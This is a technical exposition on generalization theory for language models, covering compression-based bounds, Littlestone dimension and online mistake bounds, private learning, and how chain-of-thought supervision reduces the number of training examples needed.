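Hoeffding's inequality requires independent examples, but the words of a sentence depend on one another. Whole documents are closer to independent, but there are far fewer of them. Modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, according to Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (2025). Document-level bounds therefore require extreme compression. An earlier document-level bound for OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 applied only to a version so compressed that it wrote strings of disconnected words.

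*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens instead. At each position in the training text, it takes the model's expected loss on the next token, given the preceding text, and subtracts the loss on the actual next token. This difference averages zero over the possible next tokens, whatever the earlier text was, so the differences form a martingale difference sequence. Azuma's inequality gives sums of such differences the same kind of tail bound that Hoeffding's inequality gives sums of independent terms. The rest of the derivation is unchanged, except that $m$ is now the number of tokens.

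Log loss needs one more step because it can be arbitrarily large. Lotfi and colleagues mix the model's predictions with a uniform guess over the vocabulary, giving the guess weight $\alpha$. With 32,000 tokens and $\alpha=0.01$, for instance, the loss then varies by at most 21.6 bits.

The martingale argument changes the bounded quantity to the average loss when the contexts stay exactly as they were in the training data and only the next token is redrawn. The guarantee does not cover new contexts, which make up nearly everything a user types. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different tokens can follow most contexts, so a model cannot do well on redrawn tokens just by repeating what it saw. They also estimated this loss for GPT-2 models and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. That is weak evidence, since the comparison covers only four sizes of one model family, and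 almost anything that improves with size would correlate with accuracy.

They used 1.2 trillion tokens of public text to apply the bound to Meta's LLaMA models, whose weights other researchers had already rounded to a few bits each. The table gives upper bounds for LLaMA 2. The error is the share of next tokens that the model did not rank as most likely.

| Model | Error, 2-bit weights | Error, 4-bit weights | Log loss, 2-bit weights (bits per token) |
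|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 47.6% | 47.6% | 4.28 |
| 13 billion weights | 47.9% | 49.5% | 4.52 |
| 70 billion weights | 56.2% | 62.5% | 6.14 |
| Uniform guessing | 99.99% | 99.99% | 14.97 |

None of these bounds is vacuous, and they apply to models that write good text. They also depend on more than word frequencies. Lotfi and colleagues computed the same bound for Markov chains, which use a table to predict each token from the few before it. The best bound for a chain was 10.5 bits per token, and the bounds soon got worse as the tables grew. The bound for GPT-2 with its full context was 7.6 bits per token.

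The bounds are still far from the models' actual error. Testing a model on 10,000 independent examples of unseen text measures its error to within about 1.2 points with 95% confidence. A compression bound is instead meant to connect the error to a property of the model, but for LLaMA the connection has the wrong trend. The 70-billion-weight model has the lowest training loss of the three but the worst guarantee, because at 2 bits per weight its file size alone accounts for about 20 points of the bound.

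### Bounds that improve with scale

Finzi and colleagues study models trained with the most efficient use of computation, which requires about 20 training tokens per weight. The ratio $W/m$ is then fixed at 1/20, and a larger model no longer has a larger file per token. They also replace Azuma's inequality with one that takes into account how much the loss actually varies. Let $b$ be the number of bits per weight and $V$ the vocabulary size, and write $c=b\ln 2\cdot W/m$ for the compressed size per token, leaving out a negligible term. Their bound on the gap, in nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), is

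$$c\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt{c}+\sqrt{2c}+(\text{loss added by rounding the weights}).$$

The bound depends on three quantities: the number of parameters per token, which sets $c$; the variation $\Sigma$ of the loss around the model's own expectation; and how much rounding degrades the model. Mixing in uniform guesses adds the term $\sqrt{2c}$. The older bound multiplied $\ln V$ by $\sqrt c$ instead of $c$, a factor about three times as large when $c$ is 0.1.

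With a vocabulary of 50,000 and 3 bits per weight, Finzi and colleagues estimate the four terms at about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, a total of 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is about 2 nats, and uniform guessing would give about 11. The bound on the generalization gap is therefore almost as large as the training loss, even though observed gaps are tiny when a model sees each token once.

They evaluated the bound at 4 bits per weight on the Pythia models, a family with public training data and checkpoints. Both $\Sigma$ and the rounding loss fell as the models grew, but they contribute only a fraction of a nat. The two largest terms depend on $c$, which stays constant as long as every weight takes 4 bits, so the gap can shrink towards zero only if larger models store less information per weight.

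To test this, they estimated the information in a model from its training curve. The training text can be sent to someone who trains an identical copy of the model as the text arrives, using as many bits for each token as the current model's loss on it. Subtracting the bits needed to send the same text with the finished model gives an estimate of how much the model has learned. For Pythia, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights, while the number of tokens grew in proportion to the weights. But the subtraction does not produce a file from which anyone could rebuild the model, so the estimate cannot be used in a rigorous bound.

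*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a valid code with the same advantage. It encodes a student model by specifying how to train it on text that it generates itself. At each step the student generates candidate samples, a teacher model trained on real data selects one so that the selected sample follows the teacher's distribution, and the student trains on it. A receiver with the same random seed can generate the same candidates, so the file needs to contain only the index of each selected sample. Selecting a passage takes about 3 bits if the teacher is eight times as likely as the student to generate it, and almost none where the two models agree. The total code length is approximately the divergence between teacher and student, summed over training. It does not depend directly on the number of weights or on how unpredictable the text is.

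For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the code takes about one bit per weight. In the formula above, with a vocabulary of 50,000, going from 4 bits per weight to 1 lowers $c\ln V$ from 1.5 nats to 0.37 and $\sqrt{2c}$ from 0.53 to 0.26. The resulting bounds are tighter than those from 4-bit rounding, even when Qiu and colleagues assume that rounding does no damage. On text split into single characters, the certified gap was 0.26 nats for a model with 247 million weights, while guessing uniformly over the 96 characters would give a loss of 4.56 nats.

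The bound on the loss now moves in the right direction as models grow. With the data held at two billion characters, it fell from 1.51 nats for a model with 1.7 million weights to 1.38 nats for one with 247 million. Larger models also needed fewer bits to reach the same loss. When a model trained repeatedly on 100 million tokens, the bound was lowest after about one pass and then rose, because the code grew faster than the training loss fell. This matches the usual pattern of overfitting.

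The guarantee applies to the student, which only approximates an ordinarily trained model. Producing the compressed file would take time exponential in the divergence, so Qiu and colleagues calculate its length without writing it, which is enough because the guarantee requires only that the code exists. Their code also never gets shorter when a model loses information it had learned, so the model's true information content may be lower than the calculated length.

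### Certifying a fine-tuned model

A much smaller file is enough if the prior already includes a trained model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) starts from Qwen3.5-4B, a public model with four billion weights, and counts only the changes from fine-tuning toward the file size. In this kind of fine-tuning, the model writes answers, a program checks them, and correct answers receive a reward.

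The answers are random even when the weights are fixed, which adds a source of error. Zhu and colleagues use the Gumbel-max trick, which samples a token by adding Gumbel noise to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total. Treating the noise as part of the input makes the answer a deterministic function of the prompt, noise and weights, so the earlier argument applies.

To keep the update small, they first fine-tune a teacher with a large adjustable update, then train a student to imitate it. The bound allows this because it doesn't restrict how training finds the final function. The student has 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in all, and each number takes one of five values. The compressed updates range from 3,426 to 7,987 bits, all less than a kilobyte.

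For mathematics, the update takes 7,726 bits and there are 456,285 training problems. Their formula gives a penalty of 8.6 percentage points, plus 2.2 points because they measured accuracy on a sample of 4,096 problems. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy is 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. These guarantees are much tighter than the bounds for pretraining.

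The largest improvement is on database queries, where the base model was right only about 5% of the time under strict rules for formatting the answer, so part of the gain may come from learning the format. The theorem also requires a prior that does not depend on the training problems, a condition that fails if the base model saw some of these public problems during pretraining. The guarantee covers only new problems from the same distribution. For a different distribution, Zhu and colleagues use a fresh set of labeled problems, so the compression term disappears and the bound is an ordinary test-set estimate.

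### Singular values as a measure of size

Bounds can also use properties of trained weights other than file size. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) uses the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. If most of a matrix's singular values are close to zero, a matrix of lower rank can closely approximate it. Sakai and Imaizumi measure this by $\sum_i\sigma_i^p$ for an exponent $p$ between 0 and 2. The sum is the rank at $p=0$ and the sum of the squared entries at $p=2$. The bound holds for all exponents at once, so one can choose the best exponent for each matrix after training, which makes the bound only slightly looser.

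Earlier bounds based on the sizes of the weights, including one by Edelman and colleagues, contain a factor $C^L$, where $C$ limits how much one layer can amplify a change in its input. With $C=2$ and 24 layers, that factor is about 17 million. When every matrix has width $w$ and rank at most $r$, choosing $p=0$ removes the factor and gives a gap of order $\sqrt{Lrw/m}$, up to logarithmic factors and provided the largest singular values are bounded. A matrix of rank $r$ can be written with about $2rw$ numbers, so the bound depends on how many parameters remain after removing redundant directions. At full rank, $r=w$, the bound is again the square root of the number of parameters over the number of examples, where an example is a whole input sequence.

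Sakai and Imaizumi compared the main factors of the two kinds of bound on released versions of BERT, a transformer for classifying and analysing text. The factor in their bound grew more slowly with both depth and width. But they rescaled each factor to equal 1 on the smallest model and adapted it to an architecture that the theorem does not cover, so the comparison gives only growth rates, not an error guarantee.

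### Soft preferences for simple functions

Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that results of this kind make the random-label experiments much less mysterious. In Wilson's view, a learner with a very large hypothesis class can still generalize if it has a soft inductive bias, meaning that it prefers some functions without ruling any out.

Wilson's main example is a high-degree polynomial whose training penalizes the coefficient of $x^j$ more heavily as $j$ increases. If the data lie on a line, the fitted polynomial is close to a line, because higher terms would add to the penalty without improving the fit, but those terms remain available for more complicated data. In Wilson's experiments on three problems, a penalized polynomial of degree 15 did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized polynomial of degree 15 at every sample size.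 A penalized polynomial of degree 150 can also fit pure noise exactly and still recover simple patterns from structured data. So a model that can fit random labels can still generalize well, and this is not unique to neural networks.

Transformers fit this description in at least one respect. A convolutional image network is designed so that shifting the picture should shift the network's internal response in the same way. A vision transformer has no such constraint, yet Wilson cites measurements in which trained transformers followed this rule more closely than convolutional networks did.

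The argument shows that generalization in large networks does not contradict learning theory. It explains particular networks less well, because the bounds take the training error and the file size as measured inputs and would hold equally for a model that someone found by luck or wrote by hand. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their information estimate does not explain why the complexity is low, because it depends on the observed shape of the training curve. Wilson describes transformers as having a soft preference for compressible solutions, but a preference inferred from the outcome of training still has to be explained by the architecture, the optimizer or the data.

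File size also does not determine which function a network has learned. The AND and the XOR of three hidden bits fit in files of the same length, so a compression bound gives both the same guarantee, as VC dimension does. Two language models can have the same file size and training loss but answer differently on prompts that the training text did not cover.

Some evidence connects compression to what a model has learned, but only coarsely. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on number sequences produced by short formulas and on random sequences of the same numbers, then rounded the weights to lower and lower precision. The models lost the ability to reproduce the random sequences much sooner than the patterned ones. Qiu and colleagues obtained longer codes for models trained on text than for models trained on images, and very short codes for models trained on random strings. These measurements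 separate regularities from memorized noise, but they do not identify the regularities. They also provide specific findings for any theory of the underlying preference to explain, such as the fact that a larger transformer needs fewer bits to reach the same loss.

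## Littlestone dimension: learning when examples arrive in the worst order

PAC guarantees assume that examples are drawn at random. In a long conversation, however, each input may depend on what the model did before. Online learning drops the assumption. In each round, an adversary presents an input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary reveals the correct one. In the realizable case, some function in the class $\mathcal{H}$ must agree with all the revealed labels. A learner's mistake bound is the largest number of mistakes it can make on any such sequence, however long.

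To learn the AND of three hidden bits out of 400, a learner can list every triple that agrees with the labels so far and predict each new label by majority vote. Each mistake removes at least half of the list. This halving algorithm therefore makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal{H}|$ mistakes, which is 23 here, whichever strings the adversary picks.

### Mistake trees

A threshold rule on the points 1 to 8 labels $x$ with 1 when $x<a$ and with 0 otherwise. There are nine such rules, because the number of points labeled 1 can be anything from zero to eight. The adversary first asks about point 4. If the learner predicts 1, the adversary answers 0, so $a$ is at most 4. The adversary then asks about point 2. If the learner predicts 0, the adversary answers 1, which leaves two rules that disagree only on point 3. The adversary asks about that point and again contradicts the prediction. The learner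 has now made three mistakes in three rounds, and one rule still fits all the answers. The adversary can force three mistakes in this way whatever the learner predicts.

A mistake tree records the adversary's plan. Each node holds an input, and its two branches, labeled 0 and 1, lead to the next inputs. A class shatters the tree if every path from top to bottom agrees with some function in the class. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the largest complete tree that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest one. For thresholds on eight points it is 3, because a complete tree of depth 4 has 16 paths that each need a different function, and the class has only nine functions.

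The VC dimension of these thresholds is only 1. To show that a class shatters a set, we must fix all the inputs before choosing any labels, whereas in a mistake tree the next input can depend on the earlier labels.

On the real line, the Littlestone dimension is infinite, because there is always another point between two candidate thresholds and the adversary can continue the binary search forever. The VC dimension is still 1, and 60 random examples are enough for an error below 5% with 95% confidence. A learner that predicts 1 only up to the largest point it has seen with label 1 errs only between that point and the true threshold. Its error exceeds 5% only if all 60 examples miss the region of probability 5% just below the threshold, and the chance of that is $0.95^{60}$, or 4.6%.

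Infinite classes can also be easy to learn. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the example of functions that each label one real number 1 and all others 0. A learner can predict 0 until its first mistake, which reveals the number, so the Littlestone dimension is 1.

### The Standard Optimal Algorithm

Nick Littlestone, who introduced the dimension in the 1980s, proved that it equals the best mistake bound any deterministic learner can achieve. The adversary can force that many mistakes by following a shattered tree and contradicting every prediction. The learner can avoid making more with the Standard Optimal Algorithm, which modifies halving:

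1. Keep the set $V$ of functions that agree with all labels so far.
2. For a new input, split $V$ into the functions that label it 0 and those that label it 1.
3. Predict the label whose part has the larger Littlestone dimension.

Suppose $V$ has dimension $d$. The two parts cannot both have dimension $d$, because joining their trees under the new input would give a shattered tree of depth $d+1$. So whenever the learner is wrong, the remaining part has dimension at most $d-1$, and the learner therefore makes at most $d$ mistakes.

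The dimensions are related by

$$\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})\;\le\;\mathrm{Littlestone}(\mathcal{H})\;\le\;\log_2|\mathcal{H}|.$$

If a class shatters a set, asking about the set's members in a fixed order gives a mistake tree whose depth is the size of the set. A complete tree of depth $d$ has $2^d$ paths, and each path needs a different function in the class. For the hidden AND, the Littlestone dimension is therefore between 21 and 23, like the VC dimension, so the worst possible order hardly makes this task harder.

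### Transformers with real and rounded weights

For a transformer with real weights, the order of examples can matter a great deal. Let the prompt be $n$ bits that spell a binary fraction $x$. A ReLU can give position $i$ the value $2^{-i}$ if its bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. The first position also contributes $-a$, where $a$ is an adjustable weight. A head that attends equally to all positions then outputs $(x-a)/n$, which is negative exactly when $x<a$. By varying $a$ alone, the transformer can compute every threshold on $2^n$ numbers, so an adversary can force $n$ mistakes.

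The hard-attention transformers of Yang and colleagues include this construction. With a fixed number of weights, their VC dimension grows only as $\log n$, but their Littlestone dimension can grow at least as fast as $n$. The Littlestone dimension can be infinite if prompts can have any length, or if inputs are real numbers. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel, 2025) points out that with real-number inputs, an adversary can force unlimited mistakes even when the network has only one input and one output neuron.

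Even when a class has infinite Littlestone dimension, a learner may make only finitely many mistakes on each target. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) considers functions that are 0 on all but finitely many strings. A learner that predicts 0 for every string it has not seen makes finitely many mistakes on each of these functions. The class has infinite Littlestone dimension because no single number limits the mistakes for all of them.

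Rounding the $W$ weights to $b$ bits each makes the Littlestone dimension finite and at most $bW$, as for the VC dimension. For seven billion 16-bit weights, that is 112 billion. A learner could err in every round of any sequence shorter than 112 billion rounds, which includes every conversation, without exceeding the resulting mistake bound. The bound applies to halving and the Standard Optimal Algorithm, not gradient descent, and those two algorithms would have to keep track of up to $2^{bW}$ functions.

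### What would make a mistake bound useful

Assuming more realistic inputs gives a much smaller mistake bound. Suppose an unknown threshold labels a million independent random points, and the learner again predicts 1 only up to the largest point it has seen with label 1. It errs in round $t$ only if the new point is the largest one so far with label 1. Since all orders of the first $t$ points are equally likely, this has probability at most $1/t$. The expected number of mistakes over the million rounds is therefore at most $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac{1}{10^6}$, or about 14, whereas an adversary could force a million.

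Another remedy is a margin, which keeps the inputs away from the boundary between labels. If thresholds lie between 0 and 1 and every input is at least 0.01 from the true threshold, the adversary can force only five mistakes. Forcing a sixth would require 64 candidate thresholds at least 0.02 apart, which is more than can fit between 0 and 1.

Daniely and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for networks whose neurons output only a sign. If every neuron's input stays at least $\gamma$ from the point where its sign changes, a learner can keep its mistakes to about $(\log Y)/\gamma^{4L+2}$, where $Y$ is the number of possible labels and $L$ is the number of layers. With $\gamma=0.1$, the factor $1/\gamma^{4L+2}$ is ten billion for two layers and $10^{130}$ for 32 layers. It is an open question whether the bound must grow exponentially with depth. Daniely and colleagues remark that researchers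 have not explored online learning of neural networks extensively. Their theorems do not cover attention.

A bound could also take into account which functions training favours. Suppose a learner gives each function a starting weight equal to its prior from the compression bounds, $2^{-B(h)}$ for a function with a file of $B(h)$ bits, and predicts by weighted majority. After each mistake, it discards the functions that were wrong, which removes at least half of the remaining weight but never the target's. If the target has a 24-bit file, as an AND of three bits can, the learner makes at most 24 mistakes, even when the class contains everything a transformer can compute. *Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Modern Machine-Learning* (2025) derives a similar result for log loss, with a bound that depends mainly on the complexity of the true model and only marginally on the size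 of the class. Applying such a bound to a transformer would require showing that gradient descent favours short descriptions in a comparable way.

### Regret in the prompt

When no function in the class fits all the labels, the usual measure is regret, the learner's mistakes minus those of the best function in the class. Bun, Livni and Moran (2020) state in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* that the best possible regret over $m$ rounds is between $\sqrt{dm}$ and $\sqrt{dm\log m}$, up to constants, where $d$ is the Littlestone dimension. If $d$ is finite, the regret per round therefore falls towards zero as $m$ grows.

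A language model that learns from examples in its prompt, with its weights fixed, is in a similar position to an online learner. Few experiments have measured its regret. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that the regret of models of the time often grew more slowly than the number of rounds, but also found simple cases in which GPT-4's regret did not.

In *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers*, Anand, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to predict random yes-no labels with advice from four experts, each right with a fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.9. The transformer carried a vector from round to round as its memory. After 1,000 rounds, its regret against the best expert was $-21.1$, although its training sequences had at most 200 rounds. Regret can be negative here because a learner can beat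 the best expert by combining the experts' advice and reversing the advice of those who are usually wrong. Multiplicative weights, a classical algorithm that raises an expert's weight after each correct prediction, had a regret of 4.9, and the Bayesian learner had a regret of $-27.9$. A transformer that could carry only one vocabulary token between rounds had a regret of 146.1.

Anand and colleagues also gave the task to the large language model DeepSeek-V3. Without notes, its regret was close to that of a majority vote or of following the previous round's winner. When it could write a note after each round, it kept track of how often each expert had been right, and its regret fell significantly.

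The labels and the experts' errors in these expert tasks were random, so the results do not test a worst-case bound. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) studied transformers that learn Boolean functions from examples in the prompt and found worse performance on more complex classes, but it did not test mistake bounds either. A direct test would choose each question so that the correct answer contradicts the model's likely one, then compare the number of mistakes with the Littlestone dimension, which is 3 for thresholds on eight points.

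Theory sets one limit on what such a test could find. According to *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026), a learner that can use only the last $k$ rounds cannot guarantee an average regret per round below the order of $1/\sqrt{k}$ against every adversary. A model with a bounded context therefore cannot bring its worst-case average regret to zero, however long the game lasts.

### The equivalence with private learning

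Littlestone dimension also determines which classes an algorithm can learn while protecting the privacy of its training data, even when the examples are random. A learning algorithm is differentially private if replacing one training example hardly changes the distribution of its output. Formally, if an outcome has probability $p$ before the replacement and $p'$ after it, then $p\le e^{\eta}p'+\tau$ for small numbers $\eta$ and $\tau$.

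Thresholds are hard to learn privately because the natural method places the boundary next to a particular example and so reveals it. Alon, Livni and colleagues (2018), in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension*, proved that no private algorithm can learn thresholds on an infinite set of points. Every class of infinite Littlestone dimension contains thresholds on arbitrarily many points, so no private algorithm can learn those classes either. For a class of finite dimension $d$, they proved that a private algorithm needs at least on the order of $\log^* d$ examples, where $\log^* d$ is the number of times you must take the base-2 logarithm to bring $d$ down to 1. This number grows very slowly and is only 4 for $d=65{,}536$.

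Bun and colleagues proved the converse, that every class of finite Littlestone dimension has a private learner. They first construct a learner that has some minimum probability of returning the same function each time it trains on a fresh sample. An online learner that has made all $d$ of its possible mistakes has this property, because the adversary could force another mistake if the learner had not identified the target. Most of the proof deals with samples that cause fewer mistakes. They then show that any learner with this property can be converted into a private one.

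Their method needs a number of examples that is doubly exponential in $d$. Later work reduced this to about $d^6$ and then $d^5$, and *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (Moran and Yan, 2026) reduced it to $O(d\log d)$. It remains open whether far fewer examples are enough when the VC dimension is much smaller than $d$.

So far we have learned almost nothing about trained transformers from the equivalence. Bun and colleagues describe it as mostly of theoretical interest and warn against treating it as an efficient way to convert one kind of learner into the other. It separates finite from infinite dimension, and every transformer with rounded weights has finite dimension. *Closure Properties for Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) notes that private learning of any finite class takes only $O(\log|\mathcal{H}|)$ examples, which for rounded weights is again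 of order $bW$.

Engineers who train private language models rely on tools other than the Littlestone dimension. For *VaultGemma* (2025), a model with one billion weights, Google limited the influence of each training sequence on the gradient and added random noise. This guarantees $\eta\le2$ and $\tau\le1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google chose the training configuration using scaling laws fitted to experiments, and these laws predicted the final loss to within 1%. When tested on about a million training passages, the model reproduced none of them, even approximately. But it scored 11.2% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, while a non-private model of similar size scored 39.8%. The Littlestone dimension does not predict this loss of accuracy.

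### Generating many tokens before the answer

So far the learner has predicted a label directly, but a language model may write many tokens before it answers. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) extends the online game to this case. The target is a next-token generator, a function from a string of bits to the next bit. It runs $T$ times on a prompt, and the learner must predict the last bit. After each round, the adversary reveals only that bit under end-to-end supervision, or all $T$ bits under chain-of-thought supervision.

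Let $d$ be the Littlestone dimension of the class of generators. With chain-of-thought supervision, the learner makes at most $d$ mistakes for every $T$. The proof adapts the Standard Optimal Algorithm to predict the whole chain. When two chains from the same prompt first differ, their generators assign different next bits to the same string. If the generators consistent with each chain had dimension $d$, placing this string above their two shattered trees would give a shattered tree of depth $d+1$, which contradicts the definition of $d$. So at most one chain leaves the dimension at $d$, and the learner predicts that chain.

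With end-to-end supervision, the mistake bound is $O(d\log(dT))$. Suppose the adversary can force $k$ mistakes about final bits. Replacing each question in its mistake tree with the $T$ next-bit questions that lead to that final bit gives a tree of depth $kT$. A version of Sauer's lemma for trees shows that the generators can follow at most $(kT)^{2d}$ of its paths. They must follow at least $2^k$ paths, one for each path in the original tree, so $k\le 2d\log_2(kT)$. For $d=1$, this inequality allows at most 29 mistakes when $T$ is 1,000 and 51 when $T$ is a million.

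For some classes the number of mistakes does grow as $\log T$, while for others it grows more slowly or not at all. In one construction with $d=1$, every generator follows the same baseline except on one string, where it emits a 1 and later writes its identifying number in binary. A learner that predicts individual next bits can identify the generator from its first mistake, but one that sees only final bits may need a separate mistake for each digit of the number.

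For generators that apply a linear threshold to the last $k$ bits, the best mistake bound is of order $k^2$ for every $T$, whether the learner is given the chain of thought or only the final answers. The chain of thought still makes learning computationally easier. Doron-Arad and colleagues give a polynomial-time learner that uses it and makes $O(k^2\log k)$ mistakes. Under a standard hardness assumption, no polynomial-time learner given only the answers can guarantee a polynomial number of mistakes.

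For a transformer with rounded weights, the simple count already gives a bound that does not depend on $T$. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that running each generator for $T$ steps cannot produce more functions than there are generators. The limit of $bW$ mistakes therefore holds with or without the intermediate tokens, and it is as loose as before.

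These results assume that the generator always continues a string in the same way, but language models usually sample their tokens. Doron-Arad and colleagues show that this randomness can make end-to-end learning much harder. They construct a class of two random generators for which next-token prediction has bounded regret. However, a learner that sees only the final token can have expected regret of order $2^T$ over about $4^T$ rounds, where $T$ is the length of the generated text. The average regret per round is tiny, but it continues for exponentially many rounds.

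## Chain of thought: what showing the steps saves

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) cites an estimate that these chains of thought get about five times longer each year. If the number of training examples had to grow at the same rate, long chains would soon be impossible to learn. Whether the number must grow that fast depends largely on whether the examples include the intermediate steps.

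### One generator, applied T times

Joshi and colleagues use the same next-token generators and the same two kinds of supervision as the online game, but draw the prompts at random, as in PAC learning. A generator $f$ again runs for $T$ steps, and its last token is the answer. End-to-end examples contain only the prompt and the answer, while chain-of-thought examples also contain the $T-1$ tokens in between. In both cases some generator in the class produced the data. The learner's error is the probability that its final token is wrong on a fresh prompt, regardless of whether the intermediate tokens are correct.

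The generator is the same at every step, just as a transformer applies the same weights to every prefix. An earlier model by Eran Malach learned a separate function for each step, so the number of examples needed grew in proportion to $T$ even when the training data included the steps.

A small class shows how much the steps can reveal. Each generator multiplies the last three bits by weights of $-1$, 0 or 1, then writes 1 if the sum is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. There are 27 weight settings. In this example, the target's weights are 1 for the oldest of the three bits, 0 for the middle one and $-1$ for the newest. Starting from the prompt 101, its first four steps are as follows.

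| Last three bits | Weighted sum | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | $1-1=0$ | 1 |
| 011 | $0-1=-1$ | 0 |
| 110 | $1-0=1$ | 1 |
| 101 | $1-1=0$ | 1 |

The answer is 1, which 25 of the 27 settings give from this prompt, so an end-to-end example rules out two settings. Only three settings produce the whole chain 1011, so the same example with its steps rules out 24.

### Counting examples with and without the steps

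Let the only tokens be 0 and 1, and let $d$ be the VC dimension of the class of next-token generators. A generator's answer to a prompt depends on its next bit for the prompt and for every string it might reach in fewer than $T$ steps. There are fewer than $2^T$ such strings, so the answers to $m$ prompts depend on at most $m2^T$ next bits. By Sauer's lemma, the class can label those strings in at most $(em2^T/d)^d$ ways. Shattering the $m$ prompts takes $2^m$ labelings, so

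$$m\le d\left(T+\log_2\frac{em}{d}\right).$$

The VC dimension of the $T$-step class is therefore $O(dT)$, and so is the number of end-to-end examples for a fixed error and confidence.

Hanneke and colleagues describe a simple class that does need a number of examples proportional to $T$, even though a single generator reaches only one new string per step. Each generator in the class has its own infinite sequence of bits. If the string so far is the beginning of that sequence, the generator writes the sequence's next bit, and otherwise it writes 0. The class has VC dimension 1 because a generator can give two strings the label 1 only if its sequence begins with both. The shorter string is then the beginning of the longer one, so giving the longer one the label 1 fixes the label of the shorter one.

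Suppose one of these generators has a sequence that begins 000101. After three steps on the prompts 0, 00 and 000, it ends on the fourth, fifth and sixth bits respectively, so its answers are 1, 0 and 1. Changing those three bits gives any other labeling. Similarly, running the generators for $T$ steps shatters the $T$ prompts that consist of one to $T$ zeros, and the VC dimension rises from 1 to exactly $T$.

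If $T$ is 1,000 and these prompts are drawn uniformly, a learner that sees only answers has to guess on every prompt missing from its data. To reach 5% error, it must see about 90% of the prompts, which takes about 2,300 examples. A learner that sees the steps can read the answers to all shorter prompts from the chain for a longer one. Like the threshold learner of the previous section, it can err only on prompts longer than the longest it has seen. Sixty examples are therefore enough for an error below 5% with 95% confidence, whatever $T$ is.

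Joshi and colleagues prove a lower bound for larger classes too. For every $d$ and $T$, there is a class of VC dimension $d$ such that, for any learner given fewer than $dT/2$ prompt-answer pairs, there is a target on which the learner's error is at least 25% with probability at least 80%.

When the training data include the steps, each chain supplies $T$ labeled examples for $f$, because every prefix comes with its correct next token. A generator reproduces all $m$ chains if and only if it is right on these $mT$ prefixes. By Sauer's lemma, there are now at most $(emT/d)^d$ patterns of right and wrong chains, so $T$ appears inside the logarithm and the relevant VC dimension is $O(d\log T)$. With $d=10$ and $T=1{,}000$, the inequality for answers alone allows a shattered set of up to 10,114 prompts, while the inequality for chains allows only 153. The prefixes within a chain depend on one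 another, but the argument only needs the $m$ chains to be independent, because it uses the prefixes only to count patterns.

For some classes, learning from answers alone takes almost as few examples as learning from the steps. Joshi and colleagues show that $O(\ell\log T)$ end-to-end examples are enough if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension $\ell$ (the number of mistakes an adversary can force). As in the online game, the computations on $m$ prompts form a tree of depth about $mT$, and the generators can follow only polynomially many of its paths. The theorem does not apply to the class of hidden sequences, which has infinite Littlestone dimension because an adversary can choose the sequence one bit at a time.

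### Finding the generator

The steps can also matter when they save few examples. For instance, there are only $2^{O(k^2)}$ different generators from the online game that apply a linear threshold to the last $k$ bits, so on the order of $k^2$ examples are enough for any $T$, even with answers alone. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether learning from answers alone requires that many.

The computing time differs much more, as it did in the online game. If the learner sees the chain, each token gives one linear inequality in the unknown weights, and linear programming can solve them all in polynomial time. Without the chain, the learner does not know which bits the generator read at each step. Joshi and colleagues prove that, under a standard hardness assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can reach even a fixed error below 50% in this case. Thresholds applied repeatedly can simulate threshold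 circuits of any fixed depth, and an efficient learner for those circuits would break RSA encryption.

They also construct a class that can run any short program. A Turing machine with $S$ states works from a table with $3S$ entries, one for each state and symbol it can read (0, 1 or blank). Each entry gives a new state, a bit to write and a move, so there are $6S$ possibilities per entry. For $S=100$, the logarithm of the number of programs is $300\ln 600$, or about 1,919, and the finite-class formula gives roughly 38,000 examples for an error below 5%. The formula does not include the running time. If the chain records every state, written bit and move, the learner can read the table's entries from it. To take its next step, the generator must look up what it last wrote at the machine's current position on the tape, and attention does this kind of lookup well.

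### Removing the length

The bound with $\log T$ holds for a learner that returns any generator reproducing the chains. Four arguments published in 2026 remove the $\log T$ factor by using other learners. Hanneke and colleagues use sample compression. If a few of the training examples determine the learner's output, and that output is right on all the others, then the others work almost like fresh test data. For linear thresholds on $k$ bits, a maximum-margin classifier depends on at most $k+1$ of its data points, the support vectors. Splitting $m$ chains into $mT$ labeled prefixes still leaves at most $k+1$ support vectors, which come from at most $k+1$ chains. The number of examples needed is then of order $k$ for every $T$.

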